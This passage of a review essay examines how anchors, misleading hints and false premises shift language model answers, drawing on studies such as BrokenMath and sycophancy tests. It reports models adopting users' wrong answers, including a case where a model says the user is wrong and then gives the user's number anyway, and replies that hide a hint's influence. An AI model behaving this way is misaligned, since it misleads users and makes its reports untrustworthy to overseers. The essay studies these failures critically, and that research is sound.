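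The choice of scale also matters here, because confident models would show smaller shifts in probability even if the anchor changed every model's log-odds equally. Owusu and Feldman also report that anchors had the most influence at medium certainty, not at the lowest, and an equal change in log-odds could produce that pattern too. Adding 0.5 to an option's log-odds raises its probability by 12 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by only 6 if all nine options start out equally likely.

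The results therefore match the uncertainty-weighting model's prediction that uncertain answers move further, but they don't show that language models give the anchor more weight when they are uncertain. No one graded the questions by difficulty, and certainty is a poor substitute for difficulty because a model can be confidently wrong.

Confident mistakes are the main concern on hard tasks. If resistance to irrelevant numbers depends on certainty, training can make a model more resistant by making it more certain of its answers, right or wrong, without improving its judgement of what is relevant. Confidently wrong estimates would then stay stable when irrelevant numbers were added, which could make them look reliable. A fairer comparison of two models would match them on certainty and then measure whose estimates move less.

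### Post-training and high anchors

The link between certainty and resistance was much stronger in the post-trained models. In the two base models, an increase of one standard deviation in certainty went with a drop of only 0.01 in total variation distance, which could be chance. The drop was 0.08 in the two instruction-tuned models and 0.07 in the two distilled models, which were trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

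Owusu and Feldman argue that the link also exists within each base model, and disappears only when they pool the two, because the models' certainty scales differ. The separate regressions behind this argument can't support it. They include a term for every question, and a model's certainty on a question is the same for both anchors, so they can't separate the effect of certainty from the effect of the question.

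The same regressions also compare high and low anchors, because each question has one of each. High anchors moved more probability than low ones in all six models, and the difference was statistically significant in four. People show the same asymmetry. In one experiment by Cheek and colleagues, people who had just solved 22 sums correctly estimated how many they had got right. Those first asked whether the number was more or less than 33 gave an average estimate of 29. The average was 16 both for those asked about 11 and for those given no anchor. Cheek and colleagues suggest that estimates may have less room to fall than to rise.

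The irrelevant numbers sometimes changed the models' estimates without anchoring them. In the base models, the average estimate moved towards the slot machine's number in at least 92% of cases. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it did so in 86% of cases after a high number but only 50% after a low one, which is no better than chance. The low number changed this model's answers without consistently lowering them, much as made-up words changed GPT-5.4's answers in both directions.

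The control condition also had no slot machine sentence, so the shifts include any effect of the sentence itself. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, a follow-up by the same researchers and Sarah Wiegreffe, fixed this by replacing the number in the control with a string of Xs of the same length. It used 100 multiple-choice questions with nine options each. The table shows how far the average estimate moved, as a percentage of the range of the options, and how much the correct answer's lead over the anchor changed, in logits.

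| Model | Estimate, low anchor | Estimate, high anchor | Lead, low anchor | Lead, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −11.2% | +13.4% | −1.28 | −2.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −14.1% | +20.2% | −3.69 | −7.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.5% | +4.2% | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6.3% | +2.3% | −0.78 | −1.41 |

Anchoring still occurred with the better control, although high anchors no longer affected estimates more than low anchors in every model. Instruction tuning usually increased how far anchors moved the estimates. The exception was Llama with high anchors, where the instruction-tuned version's estimates moved about half as far as the base version's. However, the correct answer's logit lead over the anchor fell more than four times as much as in the base version. Instruction tuning may have enlarged all logit differences, in which case the bigger fall doesn't mean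 that the number influenced the model more. Either way, the smaller movement in estimates isn't evidence that the model had become better at recognising an irrelevant number.

The follow-up also traced the effect inside the four models. The researchers ranked components, and the connections between them, by their influence on the correct answer's lead. They then kept the top-ranked ones in their state from the control prompt, set everything else to its state from the anchored prompt, and measured how much of the lost lead returned. Selecting connections restored much more of the lead than selecting components, so the effect seems to depend more on how components are connected than on a few biased components.

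Low and high anchors affected a given model through largely the same connections, with about two thirds of the top 5% in common. The top connections carried over less reliably between a model's base and instruction-tuned versions. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, that model's own top connections recovered 92% of the lost lead, but those chosen from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. A repair designed for one version of a model might therefore fail after further training.

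### Reasoning before the estimate

None of these tests let the models reason. A model that first works out its own estimate might be more confident in it and less influenced by an irrelevant number. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested for this benefit in seven models from four families, using five management scenarios for each of six human biases. In the anchoring scenarios, the models chose an answer on a numbered scale, with or without an anchor in the text. Kraishan ran each scenario ten times per condition and requested reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

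Anchoring appeared in all seven models. On average, the anchor moved answers by 16% of the scale, which is between one and two steps on an 11-option scale. More reasoning did not measurably reduce anchoring, but on average the models used less than half of the reasoning tokens that the larger budgets allowed.

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
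| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The service that passed on the requests in effect turned GPT-5.1's three positive reasoning limits into a single setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even with a limit of zero, so Kraishan excluded those runs and used related models without reasoning instead. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned noticeably more as its limit rose, and it stopped far short of the larger limits. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about the difference between no reasoning and several hundred tokens of it, but none about the effect of 8,000 tokens.

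Five scenarios are also too few to rule out a modest benefit from reasoning. In the main comparison, reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts, but that comparison pools anchoring with five other biases, most of which ran opposite to the human pattern. For anchoring alone, Kraishan reports that the trend with reasoning length was not significant but does not give its size.

One extra instruction, to restate every number before answering, did seem to reduce anchoring slightly. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, by an average of 1.5% of the scale, or about a tenth of the original effect, but the result narrowly missed significance (p = .057). A simpler test that counts only how many scenarios improved could not have reached significance, because even five out of five gives p = .063.

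Two earlier studies are more favourable to reasoning. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, SynAnchors, with two kinds of questions. Sixty ask for a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and 40 follow an unrelated slot machine number. They chose questions whose answers models were unlikely to know and asked each one about 100 times per condition. The table gives the share of questions on which the anchor had a clear effect.

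| Model | Comparison questions | Unrelated numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Larger models resisted unrelated numbers much better than small ones, but did only modestly better on comparison questions. The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker, because DeepSeek-R1 did no better than GPT-4o on unrelated numbers, Qwen3-235B's 5% is two questions out of 40, and these models also differ in size and training.

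The measure favours models that give consistent answers. For unrelated numbers, Huang and colleagues required a statistically significant change and an average relative difference of more than 20% between answers with and without the anchor. A model that ignored the anchor completely, but answered 50 half the time and 100 the other half, would still show an average difference of 37.5% between paired answers. An unsure model can therefore pass the 20% threshold without any anchoring, so even a slight shift can count as a clear effect if it is statistically significant. Larger models may appear to resist anchors better partly because their answers are more consistent.

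Huang and colleagues tested a prompt on two smaller models, which allows a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same. The prompt told the models to set out a standard for their answer and think it through in writing before replying. On comparison questions, where the anchor could be mistaken for a clue, the share of questions on which it had a clear effect fell from 38% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 43% to 35% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the anchor was an unrelated number, the share rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen.

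The largest models tested also do better than small ones on classic psychology questions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2023 and 2024 ten questions about judgement, including one on anchoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to each of the ten, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for only five. But the questions were already published, so the models may have been trained on them.

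The other study favourable to reasoning concerns bargaining. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model sell a product to another in 322 simulated negotiations per condition. In some, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. They scored the buyer 1 for getting its target price and 0 for paying the highest price it should accept, so a larger drop in score means that the seller's opening price affected the buyer more.

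| Buyer | Loss when the seller opens high | Loss when the buyer also knows of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 with or without the warning. OpenAI's o1 lost as much as GPT-4o until the researchers told it what the seller was doing.

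An opening price is relevant, though, because it is some evidence of what the seller will accept, so a buyer who concedes may be responding sensibly. The warning gave o1 a reason to discount the price, and o1 made better use of that reason than GPT-4o did. On a hard estimation question, the model may get no warning about which number to ignore.

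## Misleading hints and false premises

Users can't warn a model about mistakes they don't know they are making. Someone who writes "I think the answer is C" when the answer is A gives the model a misleading hint, and someone who asks for a proof of a false theorem gives it a false premise. An overseer's mistaken view can also act as a misleading hint. These mistakes don't change the correct answer, but a person's opinion, unlike a number from a slot machine, can be evidence of what that answer is.

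Suppose a user gets 70% of four-option questions right and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The user suggests C. That suggestion is seven times as likely if C is correct as if A is (70% against 10%), so a model given the user's record should multiply the odds of C over A by seven. A model that initially gave A a 90% probability and C 5% should still answer A, which remains ahead by 18 to 7. A model that gave A 40% and each other option 20% should switch to C. Both models gave the hint the same weight, so yielding when unsure can be reasonable. When the user is wrong, though, this policy leads to errors, most often on the questions where the model's confidence is lowest.

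### Yielding when sure and when unsure

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate yielding that reflects doubt from yielding that happens even when a model is sure. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions in medicine, economics and business 50 or 100 times each, without reasoning first. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of their answers:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

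Here p(a) is the share of runs in which the model chose option a. Entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same option, 1 bit if it splits evenly between two, and 2 bits if it splits evenly among four. In the second step, the model chose from four options and then saw a fifth, which was always wrong. It could keep its answer or switch. The table shows how often models switched when entropy was zero and when it was above zero.

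| Questions | Average of seven models | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% to 39.6% | 24.9% to 48.2% | 16.6% to 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% to 35.1% | 24.3% to 54.5% | 9.8% to 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% to 37.6% | 7.0% to 77.2% | 5.5% to 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% to 29.9% | 10.0% to 53.6% | 13.9% to 29.9% |

Models switched answers more often when unsure in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, although a few of the differences were tiny. They also switched more when the new option was one they had often chosen themselves, as a sensible reasoner would. Psychologists similarly distinguish people who conform because others may know better from people who conform to avoid conflict.

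Guo and colleagues use "pure sycophancy" to describe a model switching its answer when its entropy is zero, meaning it was sure of that answer. They argue that ordinary tests overestimate pure sycophancy by including questions on which the model is unsure. But leaving those questions out lowers the average switch rate by only 2 to 3 points, because models were sure of their answers to most questions.

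The name is also too strong. In the main experiment, the user only asked the model to consider the new option and never said it was right. Guo and colleagues also seem to have measured entropy on the original ten options, although the model then had to defend a choice from four. If a model was certain of a wrong answer, that answer would be missing from the four options two times in three, and the model would have to defend one it had never preferred. Some of the switching at zero entropy may come from such questions. As with anchors, a model that is confidently wrong also counts as sure, because entropy measures certainty.

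### Proofs of false theorems

A false premise can be harder to doubt than an opinion, because a request to prove a theorem implies that someone has already proved it. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) started with more than 600 problems from 2025 maths competitions for school students, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave GPT-5-mini each problem with its solution and had it write a false but plausible version. An Olympiad medallist on the team then improved the wording and discarded the weak versions, leaving 501.

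In one original problem, the task is to find every function f, defined on the integers from 10¹⁰⁰ upwards, that satisfies f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y) for a fixed positive integer c. The only solution is the function that is always zero. In the false version, the model is asked to show that a nonzero solution exists.

A model counted as accepting a false theorem if it tried to prove it without noticing the flaw. GPT-5 accepted the fewest, 28.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 the most, 70.1%. For the 318 problems that require a proof, Petrov and colleagues also checked whether each model could solve the original version. The table shows how often seven of the eleven models accepted the false version.

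| Model | Original solved | Original unsolved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47.2% | 26.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 54.8% | 22.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3% | 55.9% | 22.6 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.1% | 43.4% | 2.3 points |
| Grok-4 | 41.0% | 44.8% | 3.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.3% | 70.5% | 13.2 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.6% | 83.3% | 27.7 points |

All eleven models accepted false theorems more often when they couldn't solve the original problem, and the difference exceeded 20 points for six of them. For gpt-oss-120b and Grok-4, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Regression to the mean can't explain the pattern, because the solved and unsolved labels came from separate runs on the original problems. A small model graded the proofs from those runs, and its mistakes would tend to make the solved and unsolved groups look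 more alike.

Gemini 3 Pro accepted fewer false theorems overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro (44.0% against 49.1%), but the two were only about a point apart on the problems each could solve, and also on those each could not. Most of the improvement came from Gemini 3 Pro solving more of the original problems, roughly 48% against 30%. That is what we would expect if gains are confined to tasks the model has mastered. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b fit the same pattern, with GPT-5 20 points better on solved problems and no better on unsolved ones. But GPT-5 beat the older o4-mini by about 15 points on both kinds of problem. These comparisons are only suggestive, because each rate has a margin of error of 6 to 12 points and a stronger model's unsolved problems are presumably harder than a weaker model's.

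Petrov and colleagues also compared proof problems with problems that have a short final answer. To control for difficulty, they chose a subset of proof problems that each model solved about as often as the final-answer ones. Most models still accepted more false statements on the proof problems, by up to 22.5 points for Qwen3-235B. Grok-4 and both DeepSeek models accepted more on the final-answer problems, by 18.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.1. The form of the task therefore affects how often models accept false statements, even when difficulty is similar.

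It is less clear that the models were deferring to the user against their own judgement. Petrov and colleagues cite as evidence that Qwen3-4B, when asked to disprove the false theorems, tried to do so 97.7% of the time. But a model that couldn't tell whether a theorem was true would also attempt whichever proof the user requested. A prompt telling models to check the problem before solving it provides better evidence. It cut DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance rate by 34.4 percentage points, so the model could evidently detect many of the flaws it had been missing.

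### Right and wrong first answers

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested whether written reasoning makes models less likely to give in to a suggested wrong answer. (This is a different Feng from the one in the study of effective reasoning.) Six models answered about 3,000 questions with known answers, then answered them again with a suggestion such as "I think the answer might be B". The suggestion was never the correct answer or the model's own first answer. In another version, the suggestion was attributed to a Stanford professor.

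Models yielded more when their first answer was wrong in 23 of 24 comparisons. Feng and colleagues also conclude that reasoning protects right answers more than wrong ones. Readers can check that claim for the user's suggestion in the table, which gives the share of answers that changed to the suggested one, without and with written reasoning.

| Model | First answer right | Log-odds shift | First answer wrong | Log-odds shift |
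|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5.5% to 1.3% | −1.5 | 13.4% to 7.0% | −0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% to 8.2% | −1.9 | 53.8% to 20.0% | −1.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% to 14.5% | −0.5 | 43.1% to 25.4% | −0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% to 23.9% | −0.4 | 61.4% to 26.5% | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% to 25.1% | −1.1 | 72.6% to 34.9% | −1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% to 17.2% | +0.9 | 25.2% to 45.3% | +0.9 |

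A negative shift here means less yielding. Reasoning reduced yielding in five of the six models, and for all five the reduction in percentage points was larger when the first answer was wrong than when it was right. In log-odds, only o3-mini and Qwen fit the conclusion that right answers benefit more from reasoning. The professor's suggestion also gave mixed results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet yielded about twice as often with reasoning as without it. It is more certain that models changed wrong first answers more readily than right ones, even after reasoning.

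Reasoning can also make it harder to see that a model has yielded. When three of the open models yielded despite reasoning on these questions, their reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and then switched abruptly to the suggested one. Less often, a model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer.

The suggestion was always wrong, so yielding to it after a wrong first answer did not change a model's accuracy. A test that measures only accuracy therefore misses most of the yielding on questions that a model usually gets wrong.

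### Two results that point the other way

This problem affects *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025), which found that models resisted hints better on advanced maths than on mid-level maths. The researchers tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 100 problems from each of several collections. They added a wrong answer, which they attributed to a professor or presented as leaked data. The professor's answer was sometimes an arithmetic expression that the model had to work out. The next table averages the results for the four kinds of wrong hint. The last column shows Gemini's results recalculated to count badly formatted replies as wrong, which the paper excluded.

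| Problems | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini, all replies counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard (mid-level) | 67.7% to 58.2% | 68.0% to 45.0% | 66% to 41% |
| MATH-500 (competition) | 78.6% to 79.1% | 92.5% to 87.1% | 86% to 73% |
| AIME (harder competition) | 17.5% to 14.3% | 68.5% to 59.3% | 50% to 30% |

GPT-4o's small loss on AIME is largely a floor effect, since its accuracy started at only 17.5%. Gemini started from the same accuracy on AIME as on GSM-Hard and lost 9 points instead of 23, but the smaller loss may reflect which AIME replies were usable. The share of AIME replies in the required format fell from 73% without a hint to 35% when the professor simply stated a wrong answer, and the problems that still produced usable replies may have been easier. With every reply counted, Gemini lost 20 points on AIME and 25 on GSM-Hard, and with only 100 problems per collection, that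 difference could be due to chance.

The hints may also have been easier to reject on AIME. Marioriyad and colleagues made the hints by multiplying the right answer by a random number and adding or subtracting up to 100. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some hints may have been obviously impossible. The study is therefore weak evidence that harder maths protects models from hints.

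In the other contrary result, a stronger model gave the user's wrong answer to hard arithmetic problems more often than a weaker one did. Chang (2026), in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, took the 100 longest problems in GSM8K and added to each a wrong answer that the user claimed to have calculated. GPT-5.1 solved 76 of the problems and gave the user's number on 8, while GPT-3.5 solved 43 and never gave it. Chang argues that building a justification for a wrong answer takes ability, and that GPT-3.5 had too little to do so on hard problems.

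But a model needs almost no ability to repeat a number. On a larger and easier set of problems, GPT-3.5 gave the user's number 68% of the time with one prompt and 87% with another, so the wording of the prompt may matter more than the model's ability to justify the answer. The model's low accuracy doesn't guarantee a score of zero either, since a model can repeat a wrong answer to a problem it can't solve.

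Eight failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. In those eight cases, GPT-5.1 worked out the correct answer, wrote that the user was wrong and then gave the user's number anyway, so the difficulty of the arithmetic can't have been the cause. It gave in at least as often on the 500 easier problems, at a rate of 11.4%. The experiment shows that a strong model can fail in this way, but it doesn't show that harder problems make this failure more likely.

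### Claims that are cheap or costly to check

In most of these experiments, wrong answers to harder problems are probably also harder to refute. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, kept the problem the same and varied how hard the user's answer was to refute. (This is a different Yang from those in the GSM-DC and unhelpful-thoughts studies.) They used logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and measured the difficulty of refuting the user's answer as the smallest number of clues that together rule it out.

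In one small puzzle, a clue gives the Swede's colour as white. If the user insists that it is red, the model needs only that clue to refute the claim. If the user insists that the Dane owns the dog, the model has to combine four clues to rule it out. Both questions come with the same list of clues.

Eight models answered without reasoning, and the user then pushed a wrong answer in three successive messages. The models ended up adopting it in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. Every model adopted the wrong answer more often on the question that took more clues to check, by 7 to 43 points.

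Yang and colleagues then separated the harder questions that a model could solve from those it could not. They classified each question by the model's first answers, before any pressure, in other conversations about it, so the conversation being measured did not affect the classification. Models yielded in 3.5% of conversations about questions they could reliably solve and in 35.5% of those about questions they almost never solved. Most yielding on hard puzzles therefore came from models that could not reliably solve those puzzles.

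With maximum reasoning, the two models that used it stopped yielding on the more demanding questions. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19.2% to zero, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 12.5% to zero. Claude's drop is partly due to missing data, because it ran out of tokens on some items, mostly the largest puzzles and systems of equations. In conversations it completed both with and without maximum reasoning, its rate fell by 7.8 points.

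With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 also solved all of the more demanding questions it completed, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98%. The puzzles were no longer hard for these models, so the experiment can't show how a reasoning model behaves on questions it can't solve. *BrokenMath* provides some evidence about such questions. Models with their maximum reasoning budgets accepted between 43% and 83% of the false theorems whose original versions they couldn't prove.

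Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps reliably only when the model can check the claim. Their results on questions without a checkable answer are mixed. When users pressed for agreement with a personal choice, such as taking a warm bath rather than a slow walk, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed in 44.2% of conversations without reasoning and 25.2% with it, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed near 90%. These figures are weak evidence about robustness, because agreeing with a personal choice isn't clearly a mistake.

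Questions about unknowable quantities are more informative. One example is the exact number of stars in a particular galaxy, which the user insists is 49 billion. A model can't check such a figure, yet the eight models without reasoning adopted the user's figure in only 8.0% of conversations. Two of them never did, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 35.6%. Training can evidently teach a model to resist a claim it can't check, at least when the right response is always to say that nobody knows. That habit might not help with hard maths problems, which do have answers.

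### Invented evidence and bare answers

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added a one-sentence misleading hint to each of 8,627 medical questions. The hint was either an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare statement that the wrong option was correct. All three models tested followed the bare statement more often than the invented claim, by 10 to 27 points.

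The table compares GPT-5.4 with R1-14B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, on the three question sets. All columns except clean accuracy show how often the model chose the wrong option that the hint supported.

| Question set | R1-14B: clean accuracy | Invented evidence | Bare answer | GPT-5.4: clean accuracy | Invented evidence | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMisQA | 57.9% | 59.6% | 68.9% | 89.6% | 12.8% | 42.5% |
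| MedMisMCQA | 51.1% | 67.8% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 26.7% | 50.5% |
| MedMisXpertQA | 16.8% | 56.7% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 25.5% | 56.3% |

GPT-5.4 followed both kinds of hint, invented evidence and bare answers, more often on the two harder sets than on the easiest. It was more resistant than R1-14B on all three sets, but its advantage against invented evidence shrank as the questions got harder, from 2.3 in log-odds on the easiest set to 1.8 and then 1.3. Against bare answers, its advantage on the same sets was 1.1, 1.2 and 0.8. These figures suggest that a stronger model keeps much, but not all, of its resistance on harder questions. But the sets also differ in subject and number of options, and GPT-5.4 still answered most of the hardest set correctly without a hint.

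More accurate models aren't reliably more resistant to misleading hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and a fake answer key. Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5 had almost the same accuracy without hints, 85% and 87%. On average, the hints switched Qwen to the suggested answer 44.6% of the time, the highest rate of any model, and MiniMax 20.2% of the time, the lowest.

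In the medical study, the effect of a hint depended heavily on its supposed source. A bare answer attributed to an authority, such as a clinical guideline, made GPT-5.4 71 points more likely to choose the wrong option. The increase was 53 points when no source was given and only 4 when the answer came from the patient. The model could not detect that the guideline was invented, and it is sensible to trust a guideline over a patient's guess. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that appeals to authority and other fallacies added nothing to plain repetition, perhaps because their models had already committed to an answer.

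Readers often can't tell from a model's reply that a hint affected it. Linzmayer and Elhadad examined the replies to 1,153 of the questions and found that, depending on the model, 73% to 93% didn't mention the hint when it was a bare answer, and 10% to 54% didn't when it was invented evidence. GPT-5.4 had adopted the bare answer in 61% of the replies that didn't mention it. The two open models mentioned the hint in their full reasoning 81% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of hint, but OpenAI doesn't show users GPT-5.4's full reasoning.

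## Whether results on easy tasks predict behaviour on hard ones

When a reply doesn't show that a distractor changed the answer, people have to rely on how the model behaved in earlier tests with known answers. Most of those tests were easy for the model, so using them to predict its behaviour on harder work means extrapolating.

### What extrapolation assumes

Results on easy tasks predict behaviour on hard ones only if the hard task contains the same kind of distractor, the log-odds shift stays the same as questions get harder, and the model goes wrong in the same way.

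There are reasons to doubt all three. Hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score far more on one benchmark than on another, although its scores without them were almost equal. In GSM-DC, all four versions trained on distractors had larger log-odds shifts on problems longer than the ones they were trained on. Models also fail in different ways. Irrelevant percentages led Claude Opus 4 to do a pointless calculation on a trivial question, while adding Shakespeare's plays to the context made models stop checking their work, which mattered mostly on harder problems.

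Even if all three assumptions hold, an easy test may be too insensitive to be useful. Suppose a distractor lowers a model's accuracy from 99% to 98.5%, a log-odds shift of −0.41. The table shows the effect of the same shift on a task the model gets right 40% of the time.

| | Easy test | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99% | 40% |
| Accuracy with the distractor | 98.5% | 30.7% |
| Absolute drop | 0.5 points | 9.3 points |
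| Standard error of the drop, 1,000 questions per condition | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Questions per condition for 80% power | about 7,700 | about 410 |

With 1,000 questions in each condition, the drop on the easy test is only one standard error from zero, so most experimenters would report no effect. The 95% interval for the log-odds shift runs from about −1.2 to +0.4. On the hard task, that range corresponds to anything from a 23-point loss to a 10-point gain, so a null result on the easy test is very weak evidence about the hard task.

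Comparing two models this way is even harder. If a second model has half the shift of the first, it scores 98.8% on the easy test with the distractor, compared with 98.5% for the first. On the hard task, the second model scores 35% and the first scores 31%.

### Two sets of maths problems with opposite results

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* tested whether a model is most robust on the problems it finds easiest. The test was for an entry to the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition to tell robust mathematical reasoning from lucky shortcuts by looking inside the model.

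The competition considers only problems that a model always solves in their original form. The organisers rewrite each problem in several ways, such as rewording it, renaming things, or adding distractors or typos. The model counts as robust on a problem if no kind of rewrite lowers its accuracy by more than 10 points, and its success counts as spurious if any kind lowers accuracy by 25 points or more. Cases in between get no label.

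The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the length of the reasoning that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, produced for it. They trained linear predictors to estimate that length from a model's internal activity as it reads the question. To test whether easier problems were more robust, they used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen robust case has a lower difficulty estimate than a randomly chosen spurious one. An AUC of 0.5 means the estimate does no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means harder problems tend to be more robust.

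The AUC was 0.88 on 34 cases from competition problems but 0.35 on 137 cases from MATH. Using the first set's pattern, that easy problems are robust, to make predictions on the second would have done worse than chance.

The researchers trace most of the reversal to one kind of rewrite, labelled "domain". It lowered accuracy by at least 25 points on 86% of the MATH problems that the model had solved, and the test applied it to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest. Easy problems therefore looked fragile partly because they received this rewrite more often. Among the 39 problems that never received it, easier ones were again more robust. But the researchers chose that subset after seeing the reversal, so they offer this only as a plausible explanation.

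On the competition problems, by contrast, the rewrite that most often decided the label added a premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so the correct response was that no solution exists. Surface changes decided few labels, although that breakdown is based on seven problems. A contradictory premise changes the right answer, so it isn't irrelevant context, and the high AUC reflects whether models check a problem's premises more than whether they resist distraction.

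Models may check familiar problems less carefully. When researchers inserted contradictions into olympiad problems that Qwen3.5-4B had solved, it detected 23% of them in the most familiar fifth of problems and 39% in the least familiar fifth. Problem length explains part of this difference. If familiarity explains the rest, a model could miss more contradictions in the well-known problems that fill standard tests, and an easy test could make it look less robust than it would be on new material.

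The study also shows that a predictor of robustness can do well on one set of problems and badly on another. The method that did best in the researchers' own validation, with an AUC of 0.87, got 4 of the competition's 14 hidden cases right, while another that had failed validation got 10. Fourteen cases is a small sample, but it is enough to cast doubt on any predictor tested on only one set of problems. Every case began with a problem that the model always solved, so none of these results covers problems that it usually fails.

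### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The third assumption, that a model fails in the same way on easy and hard tasks, has had a more direct test. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that gets a question wrong tends to make the same mistake each time. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how far its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

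Two models that are both 50% accurate can differ in error-incoherence. If a model always answers the same half of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest, all its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0%. If a model instead answers every question correctly half the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other half, its error-incoherence is 50% when error is measured by squared distance.

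Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, coding, and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned about a question, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Models reason longer about harder questions, so they also divided the answers to each question at the median length. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

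That comparison is still open to doubt because, as *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out, a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one. If so, the pattern reflects the questions more than the models. Asking for more reasoning had a different effect from letting length vary naturally, as it did in the counting task with irrelevant numbers. Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

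The most direct evidence on whether easy tasks predict hard ones comes from comparing model sizes. Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they used (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the easiest questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent, meaning that a smaller share of the error came from variance. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, though the trend is noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. The trend in consistency on easy questions therefore did not predict the trend on hard ones.

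*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post by RobertM, argued that the paper shifts between its technical definition of "incoherence" and the word's ordinary meaning. A co-author of the paper replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise term. Another co-author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, described the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as complex, but the relationship between incoherence and task length as extremely robust.

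The main tasks had no added distractors, so none of this measures distraction. But each run of the multiple-choice questions included a different random set of worked examples, and these had no effect on the correct answer. Some of the variance may come from sensitivity to the surrounding text, but the study doesn't separate that from randomness in sampling. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects more broadly that the measure combines failures with different causes.

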